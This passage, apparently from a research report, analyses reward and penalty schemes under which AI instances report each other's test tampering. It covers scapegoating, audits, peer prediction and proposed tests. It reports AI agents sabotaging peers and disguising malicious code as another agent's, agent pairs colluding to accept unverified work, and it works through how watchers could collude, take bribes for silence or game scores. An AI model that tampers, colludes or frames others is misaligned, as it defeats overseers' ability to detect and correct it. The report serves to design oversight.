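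| A member that does both | 60 | 75% |
| The offender, if it expects the others to name it otherwise | 90 | 82% |
| Four members acting together, with one of them filing the report | 120 | 86% |

In the fourth case, the offender earns the reward of 40 and avoids its own penalty of 50, so it has the strongest individual motive to accuse someone else first. In the last case, four members of a group of five save 20 points each and share the reward of 40, while risking only one penalty for a false report. If the developer penalised all four for supporting the accusation, the required v would fall from 86% to 60%, but honest watchers would then hesitate to support a colleague's report.

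The simplest remedy is to stop letting the group escape a shared penalty by naming a culprit. If the developer drops the penalty or imposes it regardless, a member gains only the reward from an accusation, and the required v falls to 67%. The developer could instead keep the escape but offer no reward once it has announced the violation, which lowers the required v to 50%. Either change gives a member that really saw the violation less reason to report it.

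A larger penalty for false reports also helps deter lying. If the check cleared only half of innocent instances, F would have to rise from 20 to 60 to deter a member that both escapes the shared penalty and earns the reward. An honest watcher might still report, because its typical alarm would pass the check more often than a deliberate lie. But a larger penalty would not protect instances that an honest watcher accuses by mistake. Even with v at 75%, the 47.5 false alarms in 1,000 tasks would lead to penalties for about 12 innocent instances, alongside 40 guilty ones. A developer that cares about fairness therefore needs a more accurate check than it would need just to deter lying.

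Ye and Steinhardt's study suggests that a capable model could check accusations. The study used GPT-5-mini to decide which agents had broken the rules, and compared its verdicts with those of a stronger, more expensive system. Among the agents that the stronger system considered innocent, GPT-5-mini cleared 97% of advertisers, 82% of chatbots and 94% of fishing agents. But it could read the agents' private reasoning, and it was not judging reports written to mislead it. A developer can give its own checker the same access to reasoning, but the checker would probably clear fewer innocent instances when an accuser has tried to make them look guilty.

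### Which instance takes the blame

Because accusers can choose their target, the condition on v has to hold for the member that is easiest to blame, not just on average. Suppose a group has four innocent members, and the check would clear three of them 90% of the time and the fourth 60% of the time. The average is 82.5%, which is above the 75% that deters a member with both motives. Yet an accuser who names the fourth would lose an average of only 8 points, compared with 20 for staying silent.

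Agents looking for another instance to blame would probably pick a new one, because it has no record of honest work for the developer to weigh against an accusation. An instance that has finished its task and shut down can't explain itself, and the developer may already have deleted its context. A smaller model may not be able to explain a complicated change convincingly. An instance that had a legitimate reason to open the file in question would also be an easy target, because its name would already be in the access log. No experiment has yet tested which of these instances other agents would pick.

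Agents sometimes disguise their own misconduct as another agent's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one model had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Some deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's.

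The conflict came from the instructions, and none of the instances was trying to obstruct the others. An honest watcher in that position could have mistakenly reported sabotage. A developer should therefore check whether it has given two instances incompatible tasks before penalising either.

Some of the instances later corrected the record. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Developers can't count on instances to admit what they did, but they can make disguise harder. The system that stores the code should record which instance made each change, using credentials that no other instance can use, so the record doesn't depend on what the instances write about themselves.

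### How well models identify the responsible agent

Access records can show who changed a test, but they are less helpful when several instances contributed to a failure. A developer may then ask a model to read the logs and decide who was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task, called failure attribution. The model receives the log of a team's failed task and must name the agent at fault and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. It can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contains the mistake.

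The study's collection of logs, *Who&When*, has become a standard test. It contains 184 failures, some from hand-designed teams of agents and others from teams generated by an algorithm. Experts agreed on the culprit in each failure. The table combines results from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which gives figures for the original method of reading everything at once, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.

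| Method | Right agent, algorithm-generated teams | Right agent, hand-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, whole log at once | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71% | 64% |

The best result for hand-designed teams is 72%, from an earlier method called CHIEF. Finding the exact step is harder, but accuracy has improved faster. The 2025 study found the step in 25.5% of one set of logs and 8.8% of the other, and Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs found it in 55% and 29%.

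A developer could use such a model to check accusations, but whether this deters scapegoating depends on how the model's errors are spread among innocent agents. Suppose it identifies the right agent 71% of the time in a group of five. If its errors fall equally on the four innocent members, each is cleared about 93% of the time, well above the required 75%. If they all fall on one member, that member is cleared only 71% of the time, and another agent can gain by falsely accusing it. Before using a model as a judge, the developer should find out which kinds of instance it tends to blame wrongly.

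*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled mistakes distorts scores for finding the decisive step, so it measures methods by how much they improve on a guess from position alone. It also cites research arguing that a failure often has no single decisive step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in a newer test have several acceptable answers. When several mistakes contribute to a failure, a group may scapegoat a member by reporting its small mistake and leaving out a larger one made by another member. A check that tests only whether the accused did something wrong will uphold this partly true accusation.

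In the newer test, *Who&When Pro*, it is known which agent caused each failure because the test's creators planted the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes how they inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models are already close to perfect on logs with a single agent, so it tests them only on the 1,750 text logs that involve several. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in telling the agents apart.

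The failures in both tests were mistakes rather than deliberate violations, and the agents had no reason to shift blame. A model that is right 71% of the time on these tests could do worse when an instance has edited its log or framed another instance. It could do better on the altered test, where the developer only needs to know who changed one file.

### The accused instance's reply

People accused of misconduct can usually answer the charge before anyone punishes them. Anthropic observes that AI agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A developer could fairly easily give an accused instance a similar chance to respond. The developer would show it the alleged violation, without revealing who reported it, and ask for an explanation that refers to evidence in the log.

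A reply is most useful when the accused instance knows something that nobody else does. For example, it may have changed the test because a later instruction required it or because the test was wrong. Suppose the check alone clears 60% of innocent instances, and half of the rest can point to evidence that clears them. The developer then clears 80% of innocent instances, which is enough that a member with both motives no longer gains from scapegoating.

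The other members of the group should not judge an accused instance's reply. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which of two candidates to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An innocent instance could therefore lose a vote among its peers even if it had the decisive evidence, while a single judge with all the facts would probably clear it.

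The judge also has to consider that a report may be a lie. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the model that any scout might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%. A weaker model may be cheaper to use as a judge but easier for an accuser or an offender to fool.

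Guilty instances will use the reply to make excuses, so the judge should give weight to evidence it can check and very little to a persuasive tone. In the example, if a tenth of the offenders that watchers reported escaped the penalty by making excuses, an instance that tampered would still lose about 22 points on average, compared with 26 without the right of reply.

The developer has to keep an instance's context for as long as someone might accuse it, so that the instance can answer. If the context is gone, the developer could treat the lack of an answer as neutral and rely on the log. Treating silence as a sign of guilt would make finished instances easy scapegoats, since they can't answer.

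### Graduated penalties

Ye and Steinhardt removed an agent after one confirmed report. For future work, they suggest milder penalties, such as limiting how often an agent acts, reducing its visibility to others or suspending it temporarily. They expect these penalties to reduce the harm from wrongful punishment and allow a more proportionate response when the evidence is ambiguous, but also to weaken the deterrent.

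In the example, the penalty could be lower and still deter violations. If watchers report every alarm and the developer learns of 82% of violations, an offender facing a 20-point penalty would lose 16.4 points on average, slightly more than the 15 it gains. A wrongly penalised instance would then lose 20 points instead of 50. But such a low penalty would make staged offences profitable unless the developer also cut the reward from 40 to below 10.

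It would be safer to keep the 50-point penalty for proven violations and vary the response with the strength of the evidence. After a first report, the developer could temporarily stop the accused instance from editing tests, without deducting any points. That protects the work during the check, and the developer can lift the restriction if the accusation is false. The developer could deduct the 50 points after hearing the instance's reply and confirming the violation, and remove an instance only after several confirmed violations.

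Even a temporary restriction can encourage false reports if rivals benefit from it. An instance competing with the accused for the same task could win by getting it suspended for an hour, even if the developer later rejected the report. To offset this advantage, the developer can pause the task for both instances or extend the accused instance's deadline by the length of the suspension.

Penalties that feed into training should require stronger proof than penalties that affect only the current task, because they are harder to reverse. The developer can quickly lift a restriction on a wrongly accused instance, but can't easily undo what a model has learned. If the developer penalises an innocent instance and trains on the result, later instances learn to avoid the honest behaviour that led to the accusation, such as fixing a test that really was wrong.

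## Checking reports by audits and by comparing watchers

The developer needs proof that a report is true before it rewards the watcher or penalises the offender. It can get that proof from an *audit*, in which it independently checks a report or work that nobody reported. To audit the altered test, the developer can compare it with the original and run the code against the original. Other violations may take a person hours to establish, so a developer with thousands of instances will want to audit only some of the work.

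### Auditing some of the reports

The threshold of one third for reporting assumed that the developer audits every report. Suppose it audits only a fraction a of them and pays u for each report it doesn't audit. A watcher that invents an accusation earns u if nobody checks it and loses F if somebody does, so inventing accusations pays when

(1 − a)u > aF.

If the developer audits a fifth of reports and pays the full reward of 40 for the rest, a watcher that invents an accusation gains 32 points and loses 4, on average. To make this unprofitable, the developer would have to audit two-thirds of all reports or raise the penalty F from 20 to 160. It is simpler to pay only for reports that an audit has confirmed.

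A watcher's average payoff from a report is then a × (qR − (1 − q)F). The threshold for reporting is still one third, because a multiplies both the reward and the penalty. But a typical alarm in the example is worth only about 1.5 points to the watcher if the developer audits a fifth of reports, compared with about 7.4 if it audits all of them.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides each audited agent's credit by the probability of the audit, which restores average credit to what it would be if every report were audited. With a fifth of reports audited, an agent would gain 200 points for a confirmed report and lose 100 for a refuted one. The system chooses which reports to audit after agents submit them, regardless of their content, so an agent can't word its report to avoid an audit. However, rewards become rare and large, which makes them a noisier training signal.

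The developer also has to audit enough reports to deter offenders. With a penalty of 50, offenders gain from tampering if the developer audits fewer than 28% of reports, even when watchers report every alarm.

Audits can be wrong too. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) points out that when verification is unreliable, any scheme with penalties will sometimes punish a truthful agent. If audits are wrong 10% of the time, a watcher that reports a real violation loses 20 points one time in ten. Accusing everyone also becomes more attractive, because a tenth of the false accusations succeed. The smallest penalty that deters this rises from about 0.45 points to about 5. The example's penalty of 20 is still enough, but the developer can no longer treat a refuted report as proof that the watcher lied.

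### Auditing work that nobody reported

If the developer audited only reported tasks, it would discover unreported violations only by accident. The probability d would then be low, so offenders whose watchers stayed silent would rarely be caught, and the penalty for silence would rarely apply. Auditing a random tenth of unreported tasks sets d at 0.1 if audits find every violation in the tasks they cover. If audits find only half of those violations, the developer has to audit a fifth of unreported tasks to reach the same d.

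Random audits of unreported tasks can show whether watchers are still doing their job, though they find few violations while watchers are honest. Out of 1,000 tasks, an honest watcher leaves about 912 unreported. Auditing a tenth of those takes 91 audits and finds one violation on average, whereas an audit of a report finds one 46% of the time. If the watchers stopped reporting altogether, 100 random audits would find about five violations. These numbers are small, so the developer might need several thousand tasks to tell whether the watchers have stopped reporting or the extra violations are due to chance.

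Watchers still save the developer work. Without them, it would have to audit 300 of the 1,000 tasks to reach the 30% chance of discovery that deters tampering. With honest watchers, it can audit 28% of the reports and 10% of everything else, or about 122 tasks. Reports account for only 24 of those audits.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An Indian experiment tested most of these ideas on human auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high pollution risked losing a customer. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

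Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

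| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The first two rows count readings of airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

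Plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

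Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. So much of the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors. A developer should likewise not assume a model that reports honestly under one set of rules will do so under another.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known to be lenient would still attract customers if auditors were not randomly assigned.

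Auditors in Gujarat typically lied by reporting no violation when there was one, which corresponds to a watcher staying silent. The back-checks caught these lies because the colleges sampled from all the readings, including those that showed no violation, and took new measurements instead of rereading the auditors' paperwork. A developer that merely asks a copy of the watcher to reread the same log gets a second opinion rather than an audit.

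### Reports between borrowers

Some facts are impractical for anyone outside the group to establish. A village lender can't easily find out whether a borrower's harvest failed, but the borrower's neighbours know. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (Rai and Sjostrom, 2004) analyses *cross-reporting*, in which the lender asks borrowers about each other.

Suppose two borrowers each owe 100. One has lost her harvest, while the other could pay both debts but would rather keep the money. Cross-reporting lets the unlucky borrower tell the lender that her partner can pay, which exposes the partner to a penalty and so gives the partner a reason to help with her debt. In Rai and Sjostrom's model, these reports improve the bargaining position of borrowers who fail, and a lender can't achieve efficient mutual help without cross-reporting.

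The value of cross-reporting depends on which side contracts borrowers can make. If they could enforce promises covering every possible outcome, they could insure each other without the lender's help. According to a 2002 summary of *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, any case for joint liability must therefore rest on limits to such contracts. Cross-reports remain valuable if borrowers can agree on what to tell the lender but can't enforce promises that depend on how each harvest turns out. In Laffont and Rey's model, perfectly colluding borrowers face no such limits, and reports add nothing.

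Two AI watchers that read the same log have no similar conflict of interest, because neither loses anything if the other lies. The developer would have to create one, for example by rewarding a watcher for exposing a violation in a log that another watcher had declared clean. The developer should also keep watchers from negotiating with offenders, since the bargaining power that helps an unlucky borrower would help a watcher demand favours for its silence.

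### Scoring one watcher against another

*Peer prediction* scores a report by how it relates to other people's reports, so nobody has to find out the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for settings such as customer reviews, where nobody can check an opinion against the facts.

Rewarding watchers simply for agreeing would not work. Suppose two independent watchers, each as accurate as the one in the example, read the same logs. When one sees something suspicious, the chance that the other does too is only 39%, because more than half of alarms are false. A watcher rewarded for agreement would therefore not report its suspicion.

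Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of the other watcher's report. If the first watcher raises an alarm, the developer forecasts a 39% chance that the second will too. If the first reports a clean log, the forecast chance of an alarm from the second is 6%. The first watcher's score is 100 points minus 100 times the squared error of the forecast. The table shows the first watcher's average score if the second watcher is honest.

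| What the first watcher saw | Score for reporting an alarm | Score for reporting a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Something suspicious | 76.1 | 64.9 |
| Nothing suspicious | 83.3 | 94.5 |

Honest reporting scores higher in both rows. But if the second watcher always reports a clean log, then whatever the first one saw, it scores 99.7 for doing the same and 84.6 for raising an alarm. Neither watcher can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to always report a clean log. Honesty gives each watcher an average of only 92.9, so both could get their best scores without opening a log.

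The original method also requires the developer and the watchers to agree on the probabilities behind the forecasts, as Witkowski and Parkes explain in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Drazen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* works even if the developer doesn't know these probabilities, although the respondents must still agree on them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This rewards honesty because people who have seen something suspicious expect more alarms from others than people who haven't do. Witkowski and Parkes adapted the idea to small groups.

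Borderline evidence causes another problem. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) studies agents that have evidence of varying strength but can give only one of two answers. Methods that reward honesty when evidence is simply positive or negative generally fail here, because an agent whose evidence is close to the threshold between the two answers may do better by misreporting. For example, a watcher that is barely suspicious enough to report a problem may expect the other watcher's suspicion to fall just below the threshold, and so report the log as clean.

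### Neighbours' rankings in Maharashtra

Peer prediction has had one substantial test in a setting much like group lending. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, which of their neighbours would gain most from a cash grant. The study covered 1,345 owners in groups of about five. They then gave $100 grants to a random third of the owners and tracked the owners' profits.

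The neighbours could identify the owners who would gain most from a grant. On average, a grant increased monthly profits by 9.4% of its value, but the increase was between 24% and 30% for owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third. Hussam, Rigol and Roth's 2020 working paper found no clear gain for those in the middle and bottom thirds.

The researchers told half the groups that their rankings would influence who won a grant. This made their rankings of income, profits and assets 24 to 35% less correlated with the truth, because people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The owners had ranked each other's likely gains from a grant before hearing that anything was at stake, so the trial can't show how much the stakes would have distorted those rankings.

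Some groups also received payments for truthfulness, calculated with Witkowski and Parkes's method. An honest respondent could expect about 100 rupees extra, or two-thirds of a day's wage. The payments doubled the predictive power of what people said about others and reduced favouritism, but they hardly improved what people said about themselves. Having people show their rankings to their neighbours doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, but had no effect when grants were at stake.

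The surveyors told people that honest answers would earn more on average, but did not explain the formula. The result is therefore good evidence that a believable promise to pay for honesty can work, but weaker evidence about how people behave once they understand peer prediction. A capable AI instance might work out the formula and realize that two watchers can earn more by always reporting a clean log.

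Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings but found a coding error in one table. VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), a summary by the researchers, had said that neighbours' rankings were far better than business characteristics at identifying promising owners. The corrected figures suggest that the characteristics were the better guide on their own, and that combining them with the rankings worked best. A developer should similarly compare watchers' reports with predictions from its own records.

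*Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) describes an ongoing follow-up in Ghana. The researchers arranged 20-minute conversations between business owners, only 14% of whom had known each other before the programme. Owners' rankings of each other then matched real differences in education, business size and profit. The researchers are also testing whether predictions become less accurate when resources are at stake and whether two simple incentive schemes help, but have not yet published those results.

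### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score language models' answers without an answer key. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. If A is the answer being scored and B is the answer that the expert tries to predict, A earns

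log P(B given A) − log P(B).

An answer earns points if it helps the expert predict the other answer. If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so this uninformative equilibrium no longer earns any points. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives any participant a higher average payoff than honesty if the participants and experts share the same probabilities.

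However, the expert has to update the probabilities when the watchers' behaviour changes. In the example with two watchers, honest reports score about 0.035 on average. If both watchers started accusing everyone while the expert still used the old probabilities, each would score about 1.5, more than 40 times as much. Their scores would fall to zero only after the expert had learned to expect the accusations.

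In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

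Small experts tended to detect deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer relies heavily on a witness, so misleading testimony does more damage to the juror's predictions and earns the witness a lower score. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction would therefore suit a developer that wants to check powerful instances with a cheap, weaker model.

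These scores are too unreliable to decide whether a single report is true. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive copy of one model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, where chance would give 50%. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics and biology, had almost no relation to it in the humanities, and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge.

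The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. In groups of four copies of one model, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. But with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest copies when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues' proofs cover a participant that deceives alone and leave collusion as an open problem.

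Other work uses agreement among several models as a training target. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has several models judge another model's answers and rewards each judge according to the other judges' reports. It then trains the answering model to match the majority verdict. If most judges make the same mistake, the answering model will learn it.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method assumes that respondents draw their private opinions independently from a common distribution. Copies of one model may satisfy this assumption, but the distribution then reflects what that model tends to believe. The reward could teach each copy to report that belief honestly even if it is false.

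Giving an agent an incentive to be honest is also different from training it to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that incentive schemes usually take an agent's aims as fixed and make telling the truth serve those aims in one particular situation. Training changes the aims, and the developer needs the resulting honesty to carry over to new situations. A proof that honesty maximises a peer prediction score doesn't establish that a model trained on that score will report honestly on tasks where nobody calculates it.

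### Copies that make the same mistakes

If two copies raise exactly the same alarms, true and false, each copy's report predicts the other's exactly. Once the developer's forecasts reflect this, both copies get a perfect peer prediction score of 100 points every time, while honest independent watchers average only 92.9. A developer that chose its watchers by these scores would pick the two copies, even though the second adds nothing.

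Copies still have a reason to report their beliefs honestly, because each expects the other to believe the same thing. But this incentive can fail when one of them knows something unusual. With the forecasts of 39% and 6%, a watcher gains from raising an alarm only if it thinks the other has at least a 23% chance of doing so. A watcher that had opened an obscure file and was certain of a violation would do better to report a clean log if it expected the other to overlook the file, so peer prediction would suppress the kind of report the developer most needs.

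Copies might also agree by reading carelessly in the same way. If both looked only at the names of the changed files and raised an alarm whenever they saw the word "test", their reports would match. Neither would gain by reading further, because a report based on what it learned would be harder to predict from the other's.

Comparing watchers can still help the developer decide what to audit, but it helps much less if the watchers' errors are correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. The table applies these figures to two watchers that read the same 1,000 tasks, 50 of which contain violations.

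| Pair of watchers | Correlation | Tasks on which both raise an alarm | Share of those that are violations | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 34 | 93% | 2 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 55 | 63% | 5 |
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 70 | 53% | 7 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 88 | 46% | 10 |

An alarm from both watchers is almost proof of a violation if they are independent, but only slightly more reliable than a single watcher's alarm if they are copies. Forecasting differs from reading logs, so a developer would have to measure the correlation between watchers' errors on its own tasks.

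Using different models as watchers may not make their errors independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how real events had turned out. Combining their verdicts raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but would have raised it by about nine if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Giving watchers different evidence might therefore help more than adding another model. For instance, one watcher could read the log while another ran the original tests without seeing the log.

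### Which checks need the truth and which need independence

*High Effort Crowds* contrasts scoring workers by spot checks, which require the correct answer for some tasks, with scoring them by peer prediction, which requires only other workers' reports. For AI watchers, the choice of method also depends on whether their errors are independent.

| Check | Must the developer establish the truth? | Must the watchers be independent? |
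|---|---|---|
| Audit of a report | Yes | No |
| Random audit of unreported work | Yes | No |
| Cross-reporting | No | No, but their interests must conflict and their side deals must be limited |
| Peer prediction | No | Yes |
| Using disagreement to choose what to audit | Only for the tasks it audits | No, but the check is more useful if they are |

A developer with many copies of one model should base rewards and penalties on audits. Watchers then earn nothing by agreeing with each other, and a watcher with unusual evidence has no reason to hide it. Audits also give the developer an accurate record of each watcher's reliability, which a reputation system needs.

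Peer prediction is better suited to questions that an audit can't settle with reasonable effort, such as whether a badly designed change was careless or deliberate. Even then, the developer should use it only with watchers that have made different errors on audited tasks, and should not penalise an instance based on the score alone.

Comparing watchers' reports can make audits more efficient without affecting rewards. The developer could first audit tasks that both watchers flagged, then tasks on which they disagree. It would still have to audit some tasks that both watchers called clean, because copies that share a blind spot will miss the same violations.

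## Testing the scheme before relying on it

The conditions for honest reporting assume that an instance maximises its average score, and several depend on quantities that have to be measured. A developer should therefore check on paper that its rewards and penalties are consistent with each other, then test whether its instances respond to them.

### The assembled design

Suppose the developer puts instances in groups of five, keeps the example's values (R = 40, F = 20, M = 50, P = 50, S = 20 and k = 0.5) and exempts the reporter from the shared penalty. The offender bears the shared penalty as well as its own, so it loses 70 in total, which changes some of the limits derived earlier. The developer audits every report and a random tenth of the other tasks, which sets d at 0.1.

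| Condition | Result in this design | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watcher gains by reporting a typical alarm | Needs a 30% chance of being right, has 46% | Passes | Violations in at least 2.6% of tasks |
| A watcher loses by accusing without evidence | F must exceed about 0.5 | Passes | Accurate audits (if one in ten is wrong, F must exceed about 5) |
| An instance loses by tampering | Developer must discover 21% of violations, discovers 82% | Passes | Watchers reporting at least 16% of their alarms |
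| The shared penalty does not silence a watcher | The reporter pays none of it | Passes | The exemption |
| An offender cannot buy silence alone | R must be at least 24.5 | Passes | k below about 0.75 |
| An offender cannot buy silence with help from the other three members | R must be at least 51.5 | Fails | The shared penalty, which would have to be 13 or less |
| Two instances cannot profit by staging an offence | R must be below 110 | Passes | The offender bearing both penalties |
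| A watcher and an offender that fully value each other's points cannot profit from silence | Tampering gains them 15 and costs 14 | Fails | d, which would have to be about 0.11 |
| A threat of retaliation does not silence a watcher | Holds for threatened losses up to 47, or 52 if the offender also retaliates after random audits | Passes | Audits of unreported tasks |
| A watcher prefers preventing a violation to waiting for it | Prevention earns 0, waiting earns 40 | Fails | A separate reward for prevention |
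| Naming an innocent instance does not pay | The check must clear 75% of innocent instances, or 85% if the accuser is the offender | Unknown | The check's accuracy for the instance that is easiest to blame |

The developer could fix both failures involving silence by setting a shared penalty of 13 and randomly auditing 12% of unreported tasks. The design would then pass both conditions, though a like-minded pair would still lose only about a tenth of a point by tampering. Giving credit for reporting loopholes would fix the third failure.

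The scheme would no longer pass the first test if it reduced violations to below 2.6% of tasks. Planting violations would help prevent this, as well as test the watchers. If real tampering fell to 1% of tasks and the developer planted violations in another 3%, an alarm would be true 40% of the time.

A pass is only a prediction, and models don't always respond to points as expected. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's analysis of computer code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log never fitted into the 200-character messages the agents could exchange. The agents earned 10 points for each accurate verdict, so accepting usually earned points, and many pairs drifted into accepting everything without being told to. Cahyono then deducted 10 points for each unverified acceptance, which cancelled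 the reward. Pairs from the three models tested still colluded in 66%, 98% and 100% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the deduction.

### Four tests

**Planted violations.** The developer alters tests in some finished tasks, keeps a private list of them and gives the logs to watchers as usual. Because it knows which tasks it altered, it can count true reports, false reports and missed violations without relying on a judge. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* used a model to label violations in its simulations, and a stronger model agreed with those labels for only 81 to 89% of agents. Some planted violations should be obvious and others hard to spot, and the offenders should include copies of the watcher as well as other models.

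A watcher that fails to report a planted violation may have overlooked it or may have chosen to stay silent. The developer can give the same log to a new copy of the watcher that has nothing at stake and ask it directly whether anyone changed a test without permission. If the copy usually finds the change, the original watcher probably could have found it too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a similar method to estimate how many cases of cheating a monitor missed. It ran the monitor on cases that people had already identified. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Planted violations have the same limitation, because they cover only the kinds the developer has thought of.

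The developer should include clean tasks that look suspicious, such as ones where an instance changed a test for a good reason, like a later instruction to do so. The explanation should be somewhere in the log, where a careful watcher can find it. The developer should count these tasks separately from ordinary clean ones, since they are rarer in real work and a watcher will make more mistakes on them. If 5% of tasks contain violations, honest watchers in the assembled design would keep reporting as long as they raised false alarms on no more than about 10% of clean tasks.

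In one trial, an instance that has tampered with a test offers its watcher a favour for staying silent. The developer records whether the watcher accepts, whether it withholds its report and whether it reports the offer. The developer should vary the offer's wording, because Zeng and Rudzicz found that some models refused an openly unfair advantage but accepted the same advantage when it was described neutrally.

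The tests should also vary the size of the favour. A watcher that responds to points should refuse favours worth less than 47 to it and accept larger ones. If it accepts a favour worth 5 or refuses one worth 100, something other than the points is affecting its choice, and the developer can't rely on the limits in the table.

Some pairs should also work together for a long time without receiving any offer. Cahyono's Gemini pairs averaged about eight rejections before both agents first accepted each other's work, so a test lasting two or three tasks would probably have missed this.

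**A group penalty with an innocent instance to blame.** The developer tells a group of instances that one of them has altered a test and that every member except the reporter will lose 20 points. One member has opened the test file for a legitimate reason, which makes that member easy to blame. In some trials, the developer should be the one who altered the test, so that every accusation is false. The developer then measures how often members accuse an innocent instance, which instance they accuse, and how often the check clears it.

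To prove that agents don't gain from false reports, Liu and colleagues assume that the manager hardly ever accepts one. In their scheme, the manager accepts a report only if the accused agents then behave as the report predicts. A developer that discovers an altered test afterwards can't wait for such confirmation, so it has to measure how often its own check is wrong.

The developer also shouldn't count an admission of guilt as confirmation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. It puts the evidence that would disprove each accusation outside the files the accused agent can reach, and records separately whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it leaves its work alone. In the group test, an innocent instance might "repair" a correct test and thereby commit the violation it was accused of.

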